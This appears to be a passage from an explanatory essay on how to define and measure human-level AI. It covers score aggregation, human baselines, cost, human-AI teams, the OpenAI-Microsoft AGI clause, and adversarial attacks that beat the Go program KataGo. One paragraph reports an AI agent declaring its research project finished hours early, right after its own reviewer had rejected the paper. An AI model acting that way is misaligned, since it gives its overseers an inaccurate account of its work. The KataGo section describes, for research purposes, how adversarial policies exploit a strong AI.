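| HLMI, later version | All tasks | Human workers | Better and cheaper at every one |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Humans, not specified further | Better at most |
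| Competent AGI | Non-physical tasks | Adults with the relevant skill | Median or better at most |
| AGI Score of 100% | Ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | Full marks for every ability |
| DeepMind's cognitive profile | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with a secondary education | No single verdict |

### How to combine the scores

Suppose people score 100 on each of five tasks, and a machine scores 300, 150, 120, 90 and 10. Whether it surpasses people at the five tasks together depends on the rule for combining the scores.

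| Rule | Calculation | Result | Does the machine surpass people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (300 + 150 + 120 + 90 + 10)/5 | 134 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (300 × 150 × 120 × 90 × 10)^(1/5) | 87 | No |
| Majority of tasks | Three of five scores are above 100 | 60% of tasks | Yes |
| Worst task | The lowest score | 10 | No |

The arithmetic mean lets the score of 300 make up for the score of 10. It also rewards a developer for improving what the machine already does well. Doubling the best score raises the mean from 134 to 194, while doubling the worst raises it only to 136. The geometric mean rises to 99 in both cases, because doubling any score multiplies it by the same factor. Neither change affects the result under the majority rule.

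How the tasks are divided matters as much as the rule. Suppose someone splits the weakest task into three similar ones, and the machine scores 10 on each. The arithmetic mean falls to 99 and the machine wins at only three tasks out of seven, so both favourable verdicts become unfavourable, although the machine has not changed. The units matter too. If people are right 98% of the time, a program that is right 99% of the time scores 101 on accuracy, but it could equally score 200 because it makes half as many errors. Percentiles, which both DeepMind papers use, avoid this problem but hide the margin, because a program slightly better than the best person and one far better than anyone get the same percentile.

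Hendrycks and colleagues use an arithmetic mean for their AGI Score. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that it allows a system to look general while one essential ability is missing. He proposes a family of averages,

*M* = ((1/*n*) × Σ *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*),

where *s* is the score for each of *n* abilities and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. With *p* at 1, GPT-5 scores 58% (Fourati's figures differ by a point from the published total). It falls to 50% with *p* at 0.5, 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with *p* at −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

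The 16% figure is less informative than it looks. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny positive number, so the result depends on the number he picks. If he had used 1 out of 100, as Ying and colleagues did for AI GameStore, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. He also argues that his final figures resemble the models' scores on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in the ARC series. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests do not measure the same thing.

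Fourati is right about partial scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. But the objection does not affect their threshold for AGI. Each ability contributes at most 10% of the total, so a machine reaches 100% only with full marks for all ten, as a worst-task rule would also require. If the five scores in the example were capped at 100, their mean would be 80, and the machine would fail.

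*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is similarly strict at every stage. It groups tests into families such as reasoning and memory, takes the lowest result in each family, and requires that result to pass the family's own threshold. One of the definitions listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) leaves the scores uncombined and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a "multidimensional scorecard". A scorecard gives a fuller description, but anyone who wants to know whether the machine has surpassed people still has to decide which weaknesses to accept.

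### One machine or many

The definition of HLMI refers to "machines", so a different machine could do each task. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) makes this explicit by asking when AI systems could "collectively" do a given percentage of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many separate services together cover what people do, would qualify as HLMI if the services were good and cheap enough. But Morris and colleagues might not call any of those services AGI, because their levels apply to one system at a time, as do the AGI Score and DeepMind's profiles. OpenAI's charter says "systems", which could mean each system alone or all of them together.

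Nilsson's test counts the jobs that machines can do, no matter how many machines it takes. Developers could therefore pass it by building a special-purpose system for each job. But in the same article, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argued against that approach and in favour of "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the jobs.

The difference between one system and many is also hard to define. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system that people use, including its tools and any other AI systems it calls on. A company could therefore put a thousand specialized programs behind one interface and submit them as a single system. Burnell and colleagues accept that a model may then seem more intelligent simply because it has a better harness, much as a person might with a calculator.

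A collection of specialists might still fall short of a general system when a task comes up that none of them covers. Morris and colleagues deal with this by requiring the ability to learn new skills, which a collection could satisfy only if some part of it could train or build the missing specialist. Jobs that combine many tasks are also a problem. *Forecasting Transformative AI* points out that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. Even if separate programs could do every task, an employer could not replace the lawyer with them unless what the client said in the first interview reached the program that drafts the contract. A criterion that considers only individual tasks leaves out this requirement.

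### Whether people meet the standard

Some critics, including Goldfeder and colleagues, argue that humans are not general either, which would seem to undermine the breadth criterion. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that people cannot sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. They consider it anthropocentric to require a generally intelligent machine to do well at the tasks people happen to favour.

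This is a good reason not to define general intelligence by human abilities. It is a weaker objection to a criterion for surpassing humans, because the obvious tasks to test for that are the ones humans do. A machine can outperform people at those tasks even if neither can navigate by echolocation.

The objection is stronger against comparing one machine with all of humanity. Nilsson defended his list of jobs by saying that "humans do all of those things", but no individual is a geographer, a roofer's helper and a marriage counselor. Morris and colleagues reply that people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly, so they expect the pass mark to be below 100%. This only partly answers the objection, because most people lack the training for nearly all specialized work. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using a well-educated adult as the standard rather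 than "a superhuman aggregate" of all such adults. But they acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered every ability tested, which goes well beyond having a degree.

Both comparisons can be useful. Machines would have to match many different specialists to replace a workforce, but requiring a machine to match every specialist is too strict a test of whether it has the range of a person.

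### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject the common picture of AI progress as a line rising from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and an entity can be good at some and hopeless at others. Putting everything on one scale requires dividing abilities into types, deciding how much each type matters and choosing a formula. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that for any such model, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different result, as in the five-task example, where splitting one task into three reversed two verdicts.

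They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines abilities in ways that people do not. An AI system may be far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and this mixture may change for decades without ever resembling a person's. The system would then never pass through human level. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, similarly warns that people who expect a humanlike stage before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

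The argument affects how one should interpret tests. Image-recognition programs sometimes make mistakes that no person would, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions without anyone concluding that they lack general intelligence, yet critics often treat the programs' mistakes as proof that they understand nothing. Success can also mislead, because a machine can be good at IQ puzzles and little else, whereas in people good results may go along with other abilities. This is a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapt tests designed for people. Morris and colleagues had already warned that many such tests may lack construct validity for machines, meaning that they may not measure the ability they are supposed to.

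One reply is that AI abilities tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which AI systems' capabilities were highly correlated with the computing power used to train them. This suggests that one could roughly rank AI systems on a single scale. But people may not fit on that scale, because their relative strengths may be quite different from those of AI systems.

A better reply is that some comparisons need no scale. A machine that scores at least 101 on all five tasks surpasses people under every rule in the table, however the tasks are weighted. HLMI and a 99th-percentile profile in all ten faculties both require this kind of advantage. The argument about weights therefore counts against claims that a machine has surpassed people on average or at most things, but not against the claim that it has surpassed them at everything on a given list.

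Whether a machine surpasses humans at "every task" can still depend on how finely the list divides the work. A program might beat radiologists on chest scans overall but lose on scans that show one rare disease. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. If they are right, machines may never satisfy the strict version of the breadth criterion, though its meaning is clear. They could satisfy a looser version, but the date would depend partly on how someone chose to weight the tasks.

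### Human level as a threshold for risk and impact

AI could become dangerous or transform the economy before it reaches human level, although people often expect these things to happen together. An AI's lack of a human ability is reassuring only if the danger depends on that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a pandemic pathogen, attack power grids or do AI research without human help. None of these obviously requires the ability to keep a musical beat, which counts toward their AGI Score. A machine may also match a human's results by other means, as Deep Blue did when it made up for weaker judgement with enormous searches.

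The order in which a machine acquires its abilities may matter more than when it acquires the last one. Morris and colleagues note that strong knowledge of chemical engineering could be dangerous when combined with weak ethical reasoning. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies as human-level.

Large economic effects could also come early. If machines did 90% of the work on a research project instantly, and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth of the time, even though the machines would fail any definition that requires them to do everything. The speed-up could not exceed tenfold while people still did the last 10%, so breadth is a sensible criterion for judging whether people remain a bottleneck.

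Morris and colleagues connect risks to their levels. For example, they associate "Expert AGI" with job losses in many industries, and the two highest levels with systems that might deceive their operators. Tying risks to levels seems reasonable when the risks depend on breadth, as mass unemployment does, since displaced workers have fewer jobs to move to when machines can do most of them. However, even HLMI might not leave everyone without work. Foresight Institute appeals to the principle of comparative advantage, under which the more productive party still gains from trade if the two parties' relative strengths differ. Machines might be better at everything and still be most valuable where their lead is largest, leaving other work to people. The principle does not guarantee that this work would pay enough to live on.

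### AGI as a term in a contract

For several years, the meaning of AGI also affected Microsoft's legal rights. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore not extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but Willison points out that a contract needs something more concrete.

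In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with the range of tasks a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has also earned billions without being generally intelligent.

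Under a new agreement in October 2025, OpenAI could still declare that it had achieved AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, according to the announcement that Willison quotes. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's verdict or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would have made it harder for OpenAI to end Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but the definition does not appear in any of the statements that Willison quotes.

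The companies amended the agreement again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. The licence and the payments now end on those dates whether or not anyone thinks OpenAI has built AGI.

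## Which humans, and under what conditions

To test whether a machine surpasses people, researchers usually compare it with a human baseline, which is the score of a sample of people on the same test. That score depends on who was in the sample, how much time they had, and what tools they could use. Changing these factors can shift the baseline enough to move a machine from above human level to below it.

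In *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines that AI researchers use. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, summarizes the problems identified in that review: researchers relied on small samples or on whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of questions, and did not report how uncertain the human score was.

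Flaws in the human baseline can change the verdict. If people get 80% of 50 questions right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 69% to 91%, so a model that scores 85% has not clearly beaten them. Graduate students will usually outscore the general public on a science test, so a model could outscore the public but not the students. If people answered only the easier questions, their score is too high for a fair comparison with a model that answered every question.

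Wei and colleagues argued for human baselines that are more rigorous and more openly reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, illustrates what open reporting can involve. Under this standard, developers should state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, how well they did, what conditions they worked under, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

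Few researchers report this much. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the original studies may still have been careful, but nobody can tell from the reports.

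### One set of models, four baselines

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these tests, reduced each to two answers, and gave them to 20 AI models and to people. Each person answered some questions after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short to move one's eyes, and others after looking for as long as they wanted. Sometimes they read the question before the image appeared, and sometimes only afterwards. The table shows the accuracy of the 100 people who took the main test online, where guessing would give 50%.

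| Time to look at the image | Question only after the image | Question before the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models outscored people who glimpsed the image and then read the question, but only six outscored people who knew the question in advance and could take their time. Whether the other seven of those 13 models were above human level depends on how the people were tested, which almost no report mentions.

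Hardly anyone has to answer questions about a picture after an 80-millisecond glimpse, so beating people under that condition supports only a weak claim to surpass them. Kang and colleagues recommend the most generous of their four conditions as the standard, because models also receive the question and the image together. But they warn that people can score higher than they did even under this condition. On V\*, one of the ten tests, the answer often depends on a small detail in a large image, and participants, who could not zoom in, got 60.6% right. The test's creators had reported 98.95% human accuracy on the full set of questions, with more answer choices. A model that scored 80% would far surpass humans by the first baseline but fall well short of them by the second.

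Question format had a similar effect. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options to some of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points and model accuracy by 18 to 26. Comparing people who chose from two answers with a model that chose from four would therefore be almost meaningless.

### A scale for the whole world

Romero and colleagues propose to replace the many small reference groups with a single large one, the population of the world. They would describe a question's difficulty by the share of all people who would answer it correctly. If that share is *p*, the level of the question is

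*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *B* is the base of the scale. With base 10, each additional level means that a tenth as many people would succeed.

| Share of the world's population that would succeed | Level with base 10 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 3 |

Suppose that 40% of a sample of 15-year-olds in rich countries can solve an algebra problem, but only 10% of the world's population could. The sample alone would put the problem at level 0.4, while the world scale puts it at level 1. A model that can handle questions up to level 3 does what about one person in a thousand can do, or some eight million people. This is more informative than "human-level", and it allows comparisons between tests that different groups of people took. (When they calibrate their scales, Romero and colleagues add half a level to each result, which shifts the scale but leaves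 the distances between levels unchanged.)

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate *p*. They started with text-only questions from five sources with known human success rates. These were the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, a set of public cognitive tests called ICAR, a reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a test designed for language models. They then gave a language model each question, a description of the group that took it and that group's success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for the whole world. The estimate had to account for people's ages, schooling, languages and health, and for how much they forget after leaving school.

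To check such estimates, Romero and colleagues asked language models to predict the success rate of all test-takers from that of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroup's own rate was off by about 7. On TIMSS, which covers pupils in many countries, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. They also correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted rates did (about 0.83).

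TIMSS is also the more relevant check, because extrapolating from a sample to the whole world involves even larger differences in culture and schooling. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the errors grew with cultural distance. Small errors matter most at the top of the scale, where skill is rare and where claims that a machine is superhuman apply. If 1% of people would succeed and the model estimates 4%, the error is only three percentage points, but the level drops from 2 to 1.4.

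The base is uncertain too. A language model rated each question from 0 to 5 for the demands it makes on 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, and the designers of the ratings assumed a base of 10, meaning that each step up would cut the success rate tenfold. Romero and colleagues found a factor of about 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, where questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. A rating of 4 for attention therefore describes a much rarer ability than a rating of 4 for comprehension. These corrections rely on the same estimated success rates, so any errors in those estimates also affect the corrections.

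Even with perfect data, the scale would measure how rare a skill is, which can differ from how difficult it is. About 400,000 people speak Icelandic, so fewer than one person in 10,000 would know the Icelandic word for "milk". A question asking for it would be above level 4, although every Icelandic child can answer it. A program that reads chest scans better than 99% of humanity may also be worse than every radiologist. The world's population seems a good reference group for abilities that most people use, such as everyday reasoning, but a poor one for skills that require training.

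### Short and long deadlines

Whether a machine or a person does better at a task can depend on how much time they have. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared models with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The models did better when both had little time, and the experts did better when both had a lot. The models produced something useful quickly, but the experts improved their work more as the hours passed.

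Such crossovers also happen between machines. *ScienceIDE* (2026) compares two leading models on scientific programming tasks. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of them and Claude Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. A 15-minute test would therefore have had a different winner from a one-hour test.

Later work suggests that people no longer outperform models when deadlines are long, at least on tasks where progress is easy to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Each run ended when the researcher, human or machine, had used 40 hours of computing on one processor or when 120 hours had passed. A model's score is the computing time a human expert needs to reach a result divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3,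 so it typically needed about 17 hours of computing to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain.

Newer models also seem to make better use of a long deadline. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. But models still give up early in some other settings. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents writing a research paper spent less than half of their budget for using the model. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper, whereas a person might have used that time to improve it.

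Progress is less even on tasks where quality is a matter of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report on public models, describes fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. But METR found that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

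The TasteVal experiments contain a hint of the same weakness. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the model had to judge its own progress. Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This would move it from slightly ahead of the experts to well behind them, but the experts could see their scores, so comparing them with the model's lower score is unfair to the model. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

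### What each side may use

Medicine shows how much access to information matters. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system works in steps, as a doctor does. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what to conclude from the results.

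The main test used 304 unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026) gives the results in *의사보다 낫네*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors without references | Doctors with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very difficult published cases | 83% | 22% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | – | 47%* |

*\*Park does not say whether these doctors had references.*

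When the doctors could use textbooks and search the internet, their accuracy on the difficult cases rose by nearly two thirds, and the system's lead shrank from 61 percentage points to 47. This seems the fairer comparison, because doctors can look things up at work. Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026), which covered an earlier version of the comparison without this option, gave 85.5% for the system and an average of 20% for 21 physicians. The system's lead was smaller, at 33 points, on the more typical emergency cases, mainly because the doctors did better on them.

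The choice of doctors also matters. Park mentions an objection by the technology site TechCrunch that the participants were general practitioners and internists, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A system that simulates a panel of experts should arguably be compared with a real panel. The study shows that MAI-DxO surpasses individual generalists, which could matter a great deal to a patient who has no access to anyone else. It does not show whether the system would beat the people who normally solve these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not show that patients would fare better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

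Whether the humans can use AI is now a more important condition than whether they can use textbooks. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their human experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results. They did give both the humans and the machines the same AI programmer to write and run the code, which made sense because they wanted to compare judgment about experiments separately from programming skill. In most other respects they made the baseline hard to beat. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, gave each task to at least two of them and counted only the best attempt. Opus 5.5 therefore beat some very good researchers, but they lacked AI help with design and interpretation that many researchers now have.

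Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *AppSci-Bench*. Each task was to build an AI system for a business, such as one that checks invoices or serves airline customers. Two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit and could use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers compared them with an agent that ran on the same model but worked without a person. The table shows how well the finished systems worked, on a scale from 0 to 1.

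| Business task | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | Agent, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about clients | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
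| Banking customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

On AppSci-Bench, the agent beat the weaker of two human attempts on four of the seven tasks, the average of the two on three, and the stronger on only one. With only two attempts per task, even the stronger person may be ordinary. The agent's results are also slightly inflated because they exclude attempts in which it failed to produce a working system. ARC Prize also had to choose which human to compare against, and replaced the second-best tester with the median one in the baseline for ARC-AGI-3.

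People may have done better partly because they asked better questions. Each task began with a vague request from a simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. People obtained 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5.

Srivastava and colleagues call these scores human baselines, but the people who earned them worked with AI. Comparing the scores directly with TasteVal's baseline would make little sense even if the tasks were the same. If Jaffe and Sherburn had let their experts consult Opus 5.5, the experts could have adopted the model's best ideas, and its lead might have disappeared. The AppSci-Bench participants would probably have built less in four hours without an assistant, and the agent might have won on more tasks.

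### Better, or better and cheaper

A machine that outperforms people may still cost too much to use, and one that performs slightly worse may be widely used because it is cheap. The definition of high-level machine intelligence requires machines to produce better results than people at lower cost, while OpenAI's charter mentions only the results.

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra played better than most people but cost more. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an AI agent and a human-directed project each tried to find the best conditions for the same chemical reaction. The agent's campaign cost 13% less, including the price of running the model, because it stopped after 23 experiments instead of 50. But the agent achieved a yield of only 58.8%. The human-directed project reached 70.9%, and had already reached 63.9% when its spending on materials matched the agent's. Whether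 the agent did worse depends partly on the measure, because its best recipes used less of the chemicals relative to the amount of product they made.

In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 met both requirements. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, whose time Jaffe and Sherburn priced at $119 an hour.

A difference that large also affects what counts as a fair test of quality. For the price of one expert, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 on the same problem 32 times and keep the best solution. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could perform much better with the same budget as the people, but their evidence is modest. When they made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its total cost rose by 53% and it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so it may not have improved. Repeated attempts also help only when someone can cheaply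 recognize the best one. A scoring program can do this in TasteVal, but a hospital with 32 different diagnoses of the same patient would still need to find out which was right.

When failures are easy to detect, cost per success is a sensible measure. In ScienceIDE, Fable solved 67.1% of the tasks at $7.90 per attempt, and Astra solved 63.1% at $3.56. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives about $12 per solved task for Fable and $6 for Astra, so Fable solved more tasks but cost about twice as much for each one. The same calculation for a person depends on wages, so a machine could be cheaper than workers in San Francisco and more expensive than equally skilled workers elsewhere. Claims about cost, like claims about quality, therefore need a specific reference group.

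### People who have AI too

An employer who can buy an AI model can also give it to the staff, so the practical choice is often between the machine alone and a person who uses it. Showing that the machine beats people working without AI does little to inform that choice. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of treating a problem as solved once a machine beats people by itself. They want researchers to ask how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it.

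They argue, in part, that tests influence what developers build. If tests reward machines for replacing people, developers will neglect abilities such as asking useful questions or admitting uncertainty. They also argue that one cannot predict how well a person and a machine will perform as a team from the machine's score alone. They cite a 2021 study in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate machine can make the team less effective, because people find it harder to anticipate its mistakes. In another study they cite, people and AI together assessed medical evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either did alone.

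AppSci-Bench allows a rough version of this comparison, because the participants and the agent used the same model. On four of the seven tasks, people with Opus 4.8 did better on average than Opus 4.8 alone, though the difference in airline customer service was tiny. On the slides task, both people did worse than the agent, so access to the model evidently did not guarantee that a person would do at least as well as the model alone.

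There is a good argument against using people with AI as the standard reference group. Anyone with access to a machine can accept its answers, so the machine can beat them only if their changes do more harm than good. Suppose a program diagnoses 99% of patients correctly, an unaided doctor diagnoses 60%, and a doctor who uses the program catches a few of its mistakes without adding any. The doctor with the program does best, but it would be strange to conclude that the program has not surpassed doctors at diagnosis. This comparison tests whether people can still improve on the machine's answers. A machine they can't improve on is roughly what Yudkowsky calls "efficient", which is a much higher standard than being better than people.

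The reference group would also change with every new model. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. A baseline from people with Opus 4.6 would therefore understate what people with Fable 5 can do. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing their human experts only the technology of 2010. A fixed date keeps the standard stable but makes it less relevant to anyone choosing between people and machines today.

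Kulveit and colleagues want to keep testing machines on their own. A self-driving car needs such tests, they say, although people share the road with it and supervise the fleet. Even an employer who expects people and machines to work together needs to know how the machine performs alone as well as how the team performs. For example, a hospital that wants to know what its radiologists add to a program has to compare the team's accuracy with the program's.

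## Average superiority or dependable superiority

A program's accuracy is an average, and two programs with the same average can fail in different ways. One may miss the faint tumours that radiologists also miss. The other may find most of those but occasionally overlook a tumour that any medical student would see. People disagree about whether the second program has surpassed radiologists.

The case for saying that it has is that people make mistakes too. If radiologists miss five tumours in a hundred and the program misses two, three more patients get treatment. A patient whose tumour a radiologist missed gains nothing from the fact that the mistake was an understandable one. On this view, the machine is better whenever

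*e*ₘ × *c*ₘ < *e*ₕ × *c*ₕ,

where *e* is the error rate of the machine or the human and *c* is the average cost of an error. With error rates of 2% and 5%, the machine is better unless its errors cost at least 2.5 times as much as a person's. Strange errors might well cost that much. A tired doctor may get a dose slightly wrong, while a program that misreads a decimal point could get it wrong by a factor of ten.

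A comparison of averages does not show whether mistakes are shared. Radiologists tend to miss different tumours, but copies of one program miss the same kind, so a second copy cannot catch the first one's mistakes. The comparison also assumes that the cases a machine faces do not depend on its weaknesses. In a game, however, the opponent helps to choose the positions, so a program that misjudges one position in a million could still lose most of its games to someone who knows how to reach that position.

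### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

This happened in Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero had. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

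A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It won 99.9% of its games, but only when KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and found a more serious attack. A Go player captures stones by surrounding them. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring. More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attack.

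| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle. People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win. Other players have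 since used the attack against several other leading programs.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By the following May, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

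In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo's developer suspected that the original type processed groups of stones too locally to recognise a large ring. The researchers then trained new attackers against each defended program.

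| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024, with newer attacks added | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

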